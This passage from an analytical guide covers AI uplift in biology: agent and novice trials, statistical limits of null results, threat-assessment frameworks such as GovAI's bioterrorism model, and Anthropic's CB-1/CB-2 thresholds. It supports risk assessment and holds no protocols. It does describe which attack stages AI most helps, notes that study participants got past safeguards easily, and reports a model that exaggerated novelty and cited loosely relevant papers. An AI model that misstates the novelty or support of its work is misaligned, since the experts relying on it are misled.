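A perfect score is 1. The models did worse on the third task, which had no published method to follow. But every model that attempted a task beat the median biologist on it.

The comparison probably favors the models. All three tasks required participants to write code, while a biologist would normally design DNA with dedicated software or by hand. Some of the biologists' mistakes were programming errors. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* says that the human experts were most competitive on the task that needed biological creativity. The averages also leave out refusals, so one model has a perfect score on DNA design even though it refused more than half of the cases.

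Liu and colleagues tested one task in a real laboratory. An older model wrote programs for a robot that assembles DNA, while a person set out the materials, described their positions and sent photographs. If a program would not run, the person passed the error message back to the model. The assembly worked in all three trials. This is encouraging for automation, but three trials are very few, and a method that works only 40 per cent of the time would succeed all three times in about 6 per cent of cases.

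The model did better here than in the simulated version of the task. The researchers suspect that it didn't always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory the person kept sending it the errors until the program ran. This required very little knowledge of biology. Lee and colleagues gave their agents no such help, and acknowledge that their results may understate what an agent and a patient user could achieve.

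### Beginners using AI on a computer

A person may not get the same performance out of a model as an agent does, so an agent's score does not measure uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift directly in 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked for up to 13 hours on difficult biology problems from eight sets of tests, using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models.

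AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, or roughly three and a half times, though they still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong. The headline figure of 4.16 times is an odds ratio, which compares the chance of success divided by the chance of failure in each group. The effect is still large, and beginners with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

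AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On the eighth, where both groups had received a published paper containing the key method, their scores were similar. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper removed the need to search for information, which was where AI would have helped. If so, the paper and the model were substitutes. But the similar scores could also have other causes, because some models refused to answer and the participants' instructions accidentally omitted a required section.

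The models often did better alone than with a beginner. On one test of practical biology, for example, the models scored 0.61 and the beginners who used them scored 0.42. The beginners sometimes didn't ask for the right help or didn't trust a correct answer. A beginner who can hand the whole task to an agent might avoid some of this loss, so uplift could increase even if the underlying model did not improve.

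### Beginners in a laboratory

Laboratory experiments are much rarer. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a basic experiment with bacteria. It uses the term "real uplift" only when AI improves a beginner's practical skills enough to perform a complex task competently. This is a demanding standard, and a study of ten people can detect only a very large effect.

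The largest trial so far is by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI.

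The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. The main outcome was completing a core set of three tasks in cell and molecular biology.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

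The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, and the AI group finished about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, calls this a positive trend.

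The trend is plausible but weaker than "21 out of 22" suggests. The steps follow one another, so a group that gets ahead early will tend to stay ahead at later steps even if AI gives no further help. The difference between groups in growing cells also fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. It was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but attendance could have depended on how well the work was going.

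Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This makes sense for manual skills, which are easier to copy from a video than from written advice. But participants' problems were not limited to manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues later reviewed the notebooks and AI conversations from one of the core tasks, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work.

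| Stage of the task | People in the AI group who reached it | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 17 |

The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials because it accepted requests that mixed correct items with wrong ones. In the new count, 48 people dropped out or made wrong choices before practical skill could decide the outcome. Of the 29 who made the right choices, 12 (41 per cent) succeeded.

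Both correct advice and practical skill were needed to produce a result here. If all 60 people who requested materials had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same rate as the 29 who did, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 may have been more able than the rest. Even so, better advice alone would still have left more than half of the 60 failing in the laboratory.

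### Why the results can all be true

The experiments measured different parts of the graph under different conditions.

| Study | Newest models tested | Safeguards | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | April 2026 | On | Nothing after the first instruction |
| Liu and colleagues | Early 2026 | On | Nothing, except in the robot trials |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mid-2025 | On | Answered questions with AI's help |
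| Hong and colleagues | August 2025 | Safety classifiers off | All the planning and laboratory work |

AI can greatly improve performance on computer-based tasks but have only a small effect on success in the laboratory. Suppose a beginner has a 30 per cent chance of planning a project correctly and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of getting the practical work right. The chance of doing both is 3 per cent. If AI raises the chance of planning correctly to 60 per cent but doesn't help with the practical work, the chance of doing both rises to only 6 per cent.

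Both chances have doubled, but in a laboratory trial with 76 people in each group, that would mean about five successes instead of about two, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. The same AI would therefore produce a striking result in the planning test and no significant result in the laboratory trial.

#### Statistical power

Hong and colleagues planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core set. Experts and skilled forecasters had also expected far more success than there was, at 12 and 27 per cent. So few people finished in either group that the trial had much less power (the probability of detecting a real effect) than its size suggests.

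If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

#### Newer models

All these studies tested models that now have stronger successors. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models avoid several serious mistakes that the mid-2025 models made in the laboratory trial, and handle poorly written questions better. Both improvements should help beginners, who ask many poorly written questions.

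A new trial still might not find a large effect. Better advice would let more people reach the practical stage, but lack of skill could then become the bottleneck. Newer models may help at that stage too, if they can work out what went wrong from a beginner's results. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a similar test, in which agents interpret raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This computer test is more realistic than a quiz, but it doesn't require the agent to do physical lab work, such as keeping cells alive.

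Laboratory trials will probably always lag behind the models. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, published an account by a researcher who helped run the trial with Active Site. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. The researcher proposes a new trial about every six months, with quicker computer tests for each model in between.

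#### Safeguards

Safeguards can make a capable model look incapable. Several of the closed models in Lee and colleagues' study refused many of the riskier tasks, so their low scores there are a poor measure of their ability. The open-weight models refused much less often and performed about as well as the closed ones on the task involving the harmless protein. The researchers caution that this task was too easy to show differences between the most capable models.

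The laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers, so those filters can't explain its result. The trial's conditions were also closer to running an open-weight model than to using a model as an ordinary customer.

Safeguards were on in Zhang and colleagues' study, but about 90 per cent of the participants with AI reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted. The models were from mid-2025, so this result does not measure current safeguards. But it does show why a developer's statement that a model "has safeguards" is not enough reason to delete an arrow from the graph.

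### What a null result rules out

A null result means that a trial did not find a statistically significant difference, so the true difference may not be zero. The most useful figure is the range of effects that fit the data. For the core set of tasks, Hong and colleagues' 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without AI. That rate was 6.6 per cent, so the interval corresponds to a success rate with AI of about 2 to 17 per cent.

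The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, for beginners using mid-2025 models over eight weeks. This is useful to know because forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a fivefold effect in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But the result is compatible with AI either doubling beginners' success rate or slightly lowering it.

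The researchers tried to narrow the range by combining the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. The best estimate was 1.4 times the success rate on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this method after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is less convincing than one from an analysis planned in advance, but it is still a better summary than "no effect".

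The share of participants who completed the core set, 5 to 7 per cent, is also not the chance that a beginner could carry out a whole project. The trial made success easier than it would be outside the trial by providing the laboratory and materials, simplifying some of the work and testing the tasks separately. But it also made success harder, because participants could not study between sessions or ask anybody for help, and they had only eight weeks.

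When analysts add such a result to a dependency graph, they should record the range along with the type of user, the models, the safeguards and the tasks. For beginners using mid-2025 models, the link from AI advice to laboratory success would read "0.24 to 2.62 times, most likely a modest gain". Writing "none" would hide a possible doubling, and using the 4.16 from the computer study would treat answering questions as laboratory work.

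Little is known about how AI affects experts' capabilities, because none of these experiments compared experts who had both an AI agent and a biological tool with experts who had only one or neither. A test of raising the ceiling would require that comparison. METR's researcher considers such trials feasible but much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when nobody has done the work before.

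## Turning the map into a threat assessment

A dependency graph can show that a group is able to cause harm, but not whether it wants to, how much damage it would do or who might stop it. Analysts add this information for each actor separately, because the same stack gives a government, an organised group and a person working alone very different opportunities.

### Adding actors, intent and defences

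The analyst writes a scenario that pairs one kind of actor with one kind of harm. The analyst can estimate the actor's capability from the dependency graph, but needs other experts to assess intent, vulnerability, consequence and defences. Criminologists and intelligence officers study motives, public health officials know how an outbreak would spread, and police and suppliers know what they would notice. The evidence on intent is usually the weakest. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a low rating to the public evidence on how many people would try to start an epidemic, and suggests that security agencies may hold better data.

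The analyst then writes the same scenario without the new technology and compares the two versions to see what the technology adds. It can change both the chance that an attack succeeds and the amount of harm the attack does. An AI model might make an attack more likely to succeed but also help doctors find a treatment sooner, so an analyst who considered only the attacker would overstate the added risk.

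The budgets below come from Righetti, and the other entries are general tendencies.

| | State | Organised group | Individual or very small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $10 million to $10 billion | $1 million to $100 million | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Staff | Specialists in every field it needs | Up to tens of specialists | One to five people |
| What better AI adds | Faster work by existing experts | Expertise that the group lacks | Advice that would otherwise need a mentor |
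| Main obstacles | Fear of retaliation, bureaucracy | Secrecy, recruitment, internal disputes | Skill, time, persistence |
| Most relevant defences | Deterrence, intelligence, export controls | Informants, police, supplier checks | Supplier checks, model safeguards |

The least skilled actor does not always benefit most from a technology. If a group has money and equipment but no experienced biologist, a model that gives excellent laboratory advice supplies the only thing the group lacks. The group could therefore gain more from the model than an individual, who would still have to do all the work.

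The National Academies' *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025) describes several ways to reduce deliberate misuse. Deterrence makes an attack unattractive, either by threatening punishment or by convincing the attacker that there is little to gain. Dissuasion discourages people from developing or spreading a dangerous capability. "Pathway defeat" means breaking an attack into steps and blocking some of them. The threat of punishment works best against states, which have territory and leaders to lose, and only if the victim can quickly establish who was responsible. It does little against individuals who expect to stay anonymous, so blocking the steps matters more against them.

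Analysts should also record how dependable each defence is. The Belfer Center notes that safeguards on leading AI models are mostly voluntary, so a developer could weaken them during the period the assessment covers.

### The National Academies' framework

The National Academies say that few methods exist for assessing the risks of biotechnology consistently. One of the best known comes from their 2018 report, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, which divides the assessment of a biological capability into four factors.

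| Factor | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Usability of the technology | How easy and cheap is it to use? How fast is it improving? |
| Usability as a weapon | How much harm could it cause, and how predictable is the result? |
| Requirements of actors | How much expertise, money and organisation does it take? |
| Potential for mitigation | Could defenders prevent an attack, recognise it, trace it or treat the victims? |

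A committee of experts discusses each factor and then rates how concerning the capability is overall, relative to the others. For example, a technology that is cheap and easy to use might still rank low if its effects are unpredictable and doctors can treat them. Because the committee doesn't use a formula, it can consider unusual features. A reader who disagrees with a ranking can see which factor is responsible.

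The ranking is only relative. "High concern" means that a capability worries the committee more than others do, not that an attack is likely or would harm a particular number of people. Another committee might weigh the factors differently. The factors don't include intent, so the framework works better for comparing technologies than for assessing a particular group. The committee worked before large language models could give useful scientific advice, and its judgements about expertise need regular revision.

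### RAND's scoring tool

In February 2026, RAND published a more specialised method in *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design*. The method scores the risk of using AI to modify selected capabilities of viruses, based on the severity of the biological change and the skill of the actor.

It makes sense to combine severity and required skill because a severe change that only a few experts could make is a different problem from a milder one that many people could make. A score also lets analysts compare many cases quickly and repeat the exercise when a new AI model appears. But the score doesn't measure how many people would want to cause harm or what would stop them, so analysts have to add those factors separately. The tool's scope is also narrow, and a low score for a virus doesn't indicate the risk from toxins or bacteria.

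Scoring systems of this kind usually use ordinal scores, which rank levels but do not measure the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Adding such scores can mislead because it treats the distances between levels as if they had been measured.

Suppose a panel scores two cases from 1 to 5 for severity and for ease. Case A gets 5 for severity and 1 for ease, and Case B gets 3 for both, so each totals 6. The table shows their actual risk under two assumptions about what a step on each scale means.

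| What one step up means | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the harm, twice as many capable people | 10,000 × 1 = 10,000 | 100 × 4 = 400 |
| Twice the harm, ten times as many capable people | 16 × 1 = 16 | 4 × 100 = 400 |

Case A is 25 times worse under the first assumption, and Case B is 25 times worse under the second. Their equal totals hide both possibilities. Multiplying the scores instead of adding them doesn't help, because the numbers still have no fixed meaning. It is safer to state a rule in words, such as "review any case that scores at least 4 for severity", or to replace the scores with estimates of real quantities.

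### Multiplying the stages

The simplest calculation with real quantities is:

expected harm = attempts × stage success rates × consequence

Suppose people make two attempts a year at some harmful act. Half of the attempts have a correct plan, 20 per cent of those would get past the defences, and 1 per cent of those would get the practical work right. A success would harm 10,000 people. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, so the expected harm is 2 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 20 people a year. This is a long-run average, since an attempt would succeed only about once every 500 years.

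| Stage | Success rate | Expected harm if the rate doubles | Expected harm if success becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Getting past defences | 0.2 | 40 | 100 |
| Practical work | 0.01 | 40 | 2,000 |

Doubling any stage's success rate doubles the expected harm. But the success rate for planning can at most double, because it can't exceed 1, while the rate for practical work could rise up to a hundredfold. An analyst should therefore focus most on technologies that might change the weakest stage. That stage may not change soon, though, because it may be weak due to a very hard problem.

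The number of attempts has no such limit. If a technology doubles the success rate of the practical work and the publicity also doubles the number of people who try, the expected harm quadruples. By the same arithmetic, halving the share of attempts that get past the defences halves the expected harm, whatever the other rates are.

### GovAI's model of bioterrorism

Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, uses this kind of multiplication to estimate what AI test results imply about risk. Righetti's six-parameter model covers one scenario, in which up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The estimates below are for people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM).

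| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate | Available evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | People with this education and enough money | 20 million | High |
| Laboratory success | Share who could make a known virus in a laboratory | 1% | Low |
| Operational success | Share of those who would also succeed in the real world | 26% | Medium |
| Radicalisation | Share of those who would try in a given year | 0.03 per million | Low |
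| Escalation | Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | Low |
| Damage | Deaths in such an epidemic | 2.5 million | High |

In some tables, Righetti labels the operational figure as the share of people the authorities would catch or stop, but in the text he treats it as a success rate. The second reading fits the model's totals better.

Multiplying the first five numbers gives a 0.03 per cent chance each year that STEM graduates cause an epidemic. Righetti makes separate estimates for people with laboratory-based biology PhDs and everybody else, then considers what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a randomised trial would find that AI raised STEM graduates' laboratory success rate by 10 percentage points. In the second, expert judges would rate attack plans made with AI's help as satisfactory. The table applies the multiplication to each group.

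| Group | Annual chance of an epidemic today | With AI that passes both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.12% | 0.24% |
| STEM graduates | 0.03% | 0.69% |
| Everyone else | 0.01% | 0.21% |
| Total | 0.16% | 1.14% |

Righetti's own simulation gives very similar totals, 0.15 and 1.05 per cent. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Today, biology PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk, although STEM graduates outnumber them by more than a hundred to one. With AI, STEM graduates would account for about 60 per cent. Monitoring people with specialist training would then cover much less of the risk.

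The increase for STEM graduates is 22-fold because Righetti raises their laboratory success from 1 to 11 per cent and also doubles the number who try, because people may be more willing to attempt something that AI has made easier. These effects reinforce each other. In the simulations, raising only the graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both brings expected deaths above 100,000.

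Persistence also matters. Righetti estimates that 32 per cent of people who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8 per cent for a year. A tool that shortened a year's work to three months would therefore quadruple the share of people who last long enough.

The model's main advantage is that anyone can change an assumption and see the effect. Its main weakness is that the result depends as much on the least certain numbers as on the best known ones. If the true radicalisation rate is ten times the estimate, the risk is ten times higher. The model also leaves out states, larger groups and other kinds of weapon, so Righetti considers the result closer to a lower bound on the total biological risk from such AI.

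It is also hard to tell whether AI has passed the laboratory test. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant gain, but its results were consistent with a rise of about 11 percentage points. Its tasks were simpler, and most of its participants were undergraduates.

### When stages depend on the same skill

Multiplying the success rates of the stages works only if each rate applies to the people who have passed the earlier stages. Skilled people tend to do well at every stage, so using rates averaged over the whole population can give a badly wrong answer.

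Suppose 100 people attempt a task with two stages. Ten are experts, who pass each stage 90 per cent of the time, and 90 are beginners, who pass each stage 10 per cent of the time. About nine people will finish: eight experts (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and one beginner (90 × 0.1 × 0.1). The average success rate across all 100 people is 18 per cent at each stage, and multiplying 0.18 by 0.18 would give an estimate of only about three.

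The analyst can correct this by using the second-stage success rate among people who passed the first stage. Of those 18 people, nine pass the second stage, so the rate is 50 per cent and the overall probability of success is 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09.

But this corrected rate no longer holds if a technology changes who passes the first stage. Suppose AI helps beginners pass the first stage 90 per cent of the time but doesn't help with the second. Then 90 people reach the second stage. An analyst who still used 50 per cent would predict 45 successes, but there would be only about 16, because most of the people at the second stage are now beginners, who are less skilled than most of those who reached it before.

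Righetti addresses this problem in the GovAI model by keeping the operational success rate at 26 per cent, even though AI that passes both tests would help with operational planning. The people who newly succeed in the laboratory would on average be less able than those who can succeed today, and Righetti assumes that this roughly cancels the help from AI. The direction of the adjustment is right, but there is little evidence about its size.

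The best solution is to divide the actors into groups with similar skills, calculate each group's risk and add the results. Righetti partly does this by using three groups, though skill still varies a lot among 20 million graduates.

### Ranges, confidence and expert judgement

Because many of these numbers are guesses, a single answer would look more certain than it is. Righetti therefore gives each parameter a range. A Monte Carlo simulation picks a random value from each range, multiplies the values together and repeats this 100,000 times. For today's risk, the middle 90 per cent of results run from 146 to 35,000 expected deaths a year, a difference of about 240 times.

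Righetti reports a central figure of about 2,000 deaths a year, although multiplying a 0.15 per cent chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750. The reported figure is the median of the simulations, and a few very large results can raise an average without moving the median. Someone comparing two assessments should check that both report the same kind of figure.

Analysts should also separate likelihood from confidence. When US intelligence agencies call an event "likely", they mean it has a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. They separately state their confidence in that judgement, based on the quality of the evidence. For example, one can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads. Someone who knows nothing about two tennis players might also give each a 50 per cent chance of winning, but a little information could change that estimate completely.

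Where data are scarce, analysts can collect expert judgements in a structured way. Each expert gives estimates and reasons separately, reads the others' reasons and can then revise the estimates. This makes it harder for a confident or senior person to sway the group. *Assessing the Impacts of Technology Maturity and Diffusion on Malicious Biological Agent Development Capabilities* (Del Castello and Willis, 2025) uses expert judgements to link the maturity and spread of technologies to what malicious actors could do with them. Del Castello and Willis designed the method so that other analysts could repeat it as the technologies change.

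Righetti asked six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, to review the GovAI model. They gave a low and a high estimate for each parameter, saw the results these produced, and could then give a different answer from the model's. The typical range widened at each step, from a factor of about ten for the number of capable people to a hundred for the chance of an epidemic and a thousand for expected deaths.

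The reviewers' central estimates were broadly similar to Righetti's, but this agreement is weaker evidence because they had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have influenced their answers. The reviewers also disagreed with Righetti about the effect of AI. Their median estimate of expected deaths rose 40 per cent, from 5,000 to 7,000 a year, whereas Righetti's rose sevenfold. That difference matters more for a decision about AI safeguards than the similarity of the totals.

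Averages can also hide disagreement. In a separate, larger survey, experts split into two camps on whether any known virus design could start an epidemic. If half of a panel says 10 per cent and half says 90 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, a figure no one on the panel gave. The analyst should report both camps and find out what evidence would settle the question.

### The argument from organisation and social setting

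Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who study the history of biological weapons programmes, object to the habit of inferring threats from technology. They argue that organisation, management and social setting determine whether people can make a technology work. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Ouagrham-Gormley shows that secrecy damaged past programmes because managers who kept teams apart to prevent leaks also stopped scientists from learning from one another. Vogel argues in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that assessments give too much weight to materials and equipment and too little to how laboratories work. In their 2018 study of the gene-editing method CRISPR, the two argue that people who call it easy to use overlook the skills and teamwork it requires.

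Past spending gives their argument some support. According to figures Righetti cites, Iraq spent about $80 million on biological weapons and South Africa about $30 million. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, spent about $60 million on weapons of mass destruction of all kinds. Its budget was comparable to a small state's, but money and equipment were evidently not enough, because the cult failed several times to make biological weapons and turned to the nerve gas sarin instead. The comparison is rough because the figures cover different kinds of weapon and may not use the same year's prices.

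The historical record is a limited guide to the future because there have been few such programmes, and researchers know only about those that came to light. Those programmes also took place before AI could answer scientists' questions. If one model can advise on several subjects, a group may need fewer specialists and so have fewer problems recruiting, managing and trusting them.

A smaller group is more likely to keep a plot secret. Suppose, for illustration, that each member has a 10 per cent chance each year of revealing it. A group of ten has a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for a year (0.9¹⁰), while a group of three has a 73 per cent chance (0.9³). AI that replaced seven of the ten members would therefore roughly double the group's chance of staying secret, even if it did nothing to improve the science.

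Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that current models already raise the risk. They want better tests of whether a model can guide a user through the elements that decide success. A more sceptical review by Hooker and her co-authors, first posted in December 2024, found that studies of AI and biological risk were often speculative or had immature methods. They argued that a claim about risk needs a sound account of how AI would cause harm and a robust test of that account. The review also concluded that the models of its time posed no immediate risk. That conclusion is out of date because much stronger models and larger experiments have since appeared, but the review's standard for evidence is still good.

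AI probably weakens some of the limits that Vogel and Ouagrham-Gormley describe more than others. It can supply knowledge that once required another specialist, but it can't make people trust one another or give a group a steady purpose. Analysts can include these limits in the map by recording how many people have to cooperate, how they share what they learn, and how secrecy hinders their work. They can then assess which of these AI changes, instead of treating "social factors" as one fixed barrier.

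### How AI developers set thresholds

An AI developer has to decide whether to release a model long before anyone can measure its effect on the world. Developers therefore define capability thresholds in advance and attach safeguards to them. Anthropic uses two for chemical and biological weapons. By its definitions, a model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could in effect replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons, giving a well-resourced team expertise it could not otherwise get.

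| Model | Date in 2026 | Anthropic's decision on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Before September | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | Not reached, with some uncertainty |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Not reached |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November | Not reached |

Anthropic said that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model can therefore fall short of CB-2 and still provide serious uplift. The decisions may also not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updated the threshold for novel weapons.

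Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 bases the September decision largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the older model below CB-2. Anthropic concluded that these weaknesses limited Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce experts. It treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and released it with the expanded biological safeguards already used for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

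For the November decision on Mythos 5.2, expert participants used the model on demanding projects. Some worked on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and others on a task involving rare earths. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main results:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
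- Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model.
- No project has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often exaggerated how new an idea was and cited papers that were only loosely relevant.

The time savings are large, but graders and participants estimated them rather than measuring them against a group that worked without AI. The low feasibility scores support Anthropic's decision more directly. If experts using the model can't produce a workable plan, the model is probably not replacing the rarest experts.

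Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he asks what result would have changed the decision and doubts that the method would catch a step change in advance. This criticism seems right. When a developer compares each model only with the last, every increase can look modest while the total becomes large. Two more increases in the same proportion would raise the estimated saving from 15 days to about 48, and the published results don't show whether that would be enough to reach CB-2. A limit set beforehand, such as an average feasibility score of 5, would be somewhat arbitrary, but it would let outsiders see when a model had crossed it.

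Anthropic has a clearer limit for AI research. One of its thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside the company about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 didn't trigger the threshold, but Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to argue that the company couldn't confidently rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of the progress it expected from future models. The numerical limit didn't prevent the dispute, but it gave both sides a specific question to argue about.

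Outside checks could also help. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* criticises Anthropic's dependence on tests that need many human participants, and calls for assessment by third parties. Tests with human participants are more realistic than automated ones, but slow and hard for others to repeat. The National Academies warn that tests before release can miss real dangers or find ones that don't exist.

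Even a good test covers only the model and software available on that day. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the failures that hold these models back. Participants in the November tests reported significant problems with the product and its tools that were not necessarily caused by the model, so better software might improve the results without a new model. Anthropic can respond to such improvements because it still controls access. TechRadar reports that Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, with biology safeguards, while users have to apply for Mythos 5.2. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control, so its threshold decision has to allow for improvements that other people will make later.

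## Projecting the stack and setting warning signs

A threat assessment can go out of date before anyone acts on it. A screening rule may take a year to come into force and a new laboratory several years to build, so analysts also have to estimate how the stack will have changed by then.

### Projecting each layer first

The layers change at different speeds, so it helps to project each one separately and then put the results back into the dependency graph. The enzyme team can design 200 enzymes a week, get DNA for 60 and test 20. Suppose, using invented rates, that its design capacity doubles every year, its DNA supply grows by 50 per cent a year and its testing capacity grows by 10 per cent a year.

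| | Designs | DNA | Testing | Tested per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| In three years, on these trends | 1,600 | 202 | 27 | 27 |
| In three years, with cheap testing robots | 1,600 | 202 | 400 | 202 |

Design capacity grows eightfold, but output grows by only a third without robots and tenfold with them. The team therefore most needs to know when cheap robots will arrive, and even a large error in the design trend hardly matters.

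An analyst assessing a threat asks which combinations of changes would alter the judgement. If each of five layers has a low, central and high projection, there are 243 combinations (3⁵), but most leave the same bottleneck in place and need no separate assessment.

Layers can also improve together. If three advances each have a 20 per cent chance of arriving within two years and are independent, the chance of all three is 0.8 per cent. But if one better AI agent would bring about all three, the chance could be close to 20 per cent.

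### Five ways to look ahead

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Trend extrapolation | Repeated measurements on one scale | The cause of the trend changes, or the test becomes too easy |
| Technology readiness levels | Evidence of what has worked, and under what conditions | They show how mature a technology is, not how fast it will mature |
| Expert elicitation | Specific questions and varied experts | Experts share the same blind spots |
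| Horizon scanning | Wide reading and regular repetition | It produces long lists without probabilities |
| Scenarios | A detailed account of one possible future | A vivid story seems more likely than it is |

Trend projections depend on the measure used, even though they look like the most objective kind. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given success rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, while the fourth was best fitted by a straight line. Test results may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Naam, in *The Most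 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the tasks AI could reliably complete inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted.

Readiness levels usually run from 1, where scientists have observed a basic principle, to 9, where a system has worked in normal use. They help distinguish an impressive paper from a working product. *Biological AI models* (2026), a study of 480 models by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, looked at real-world readiness. However, a stack can contain several mature parts that nobody has yet made work together, so the whole stack needs its own rating.

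Horizon scans can cover many technologies. For the World Economic Forum's 2026 list of ten emerging technologies, the publisher Frontiers used AI to screen more than 1,200 candidates before experts reviewed them, according to *Tech race moves from AI to factories, hospitals, and power grids* (2026). The US intelligence community has tried to automate the whole process. VerWey describes a programme from 2010 that searched papers and patents for signs of emerging technologies, and a related one that forecast the dates of particular milestones.

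Scenarios are most useful for finding the next bottleneck. METR's *Notes* describe an exercise in which its researchers spent two hours pretending to have AI that could complete tasks that take about 200 hours. Such an exercise can show what people would still have to do themselves, but it can't show when such AI will exist.

### NTI's horizon scans

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* review AI in the life sciences every six months and look three years ahead. For each scan, NTI reads research papers, model evaluations and company disclosures, and consults about 10 to 20 experts. A working group then comments on the draft findings and identifies gaps. NTI brings in new experts each time but also invites earlier ones back. Inviting them back makes it easier to tell whether the technology has changed or only the panel, although they may be reluctant to abandon their earlier views.

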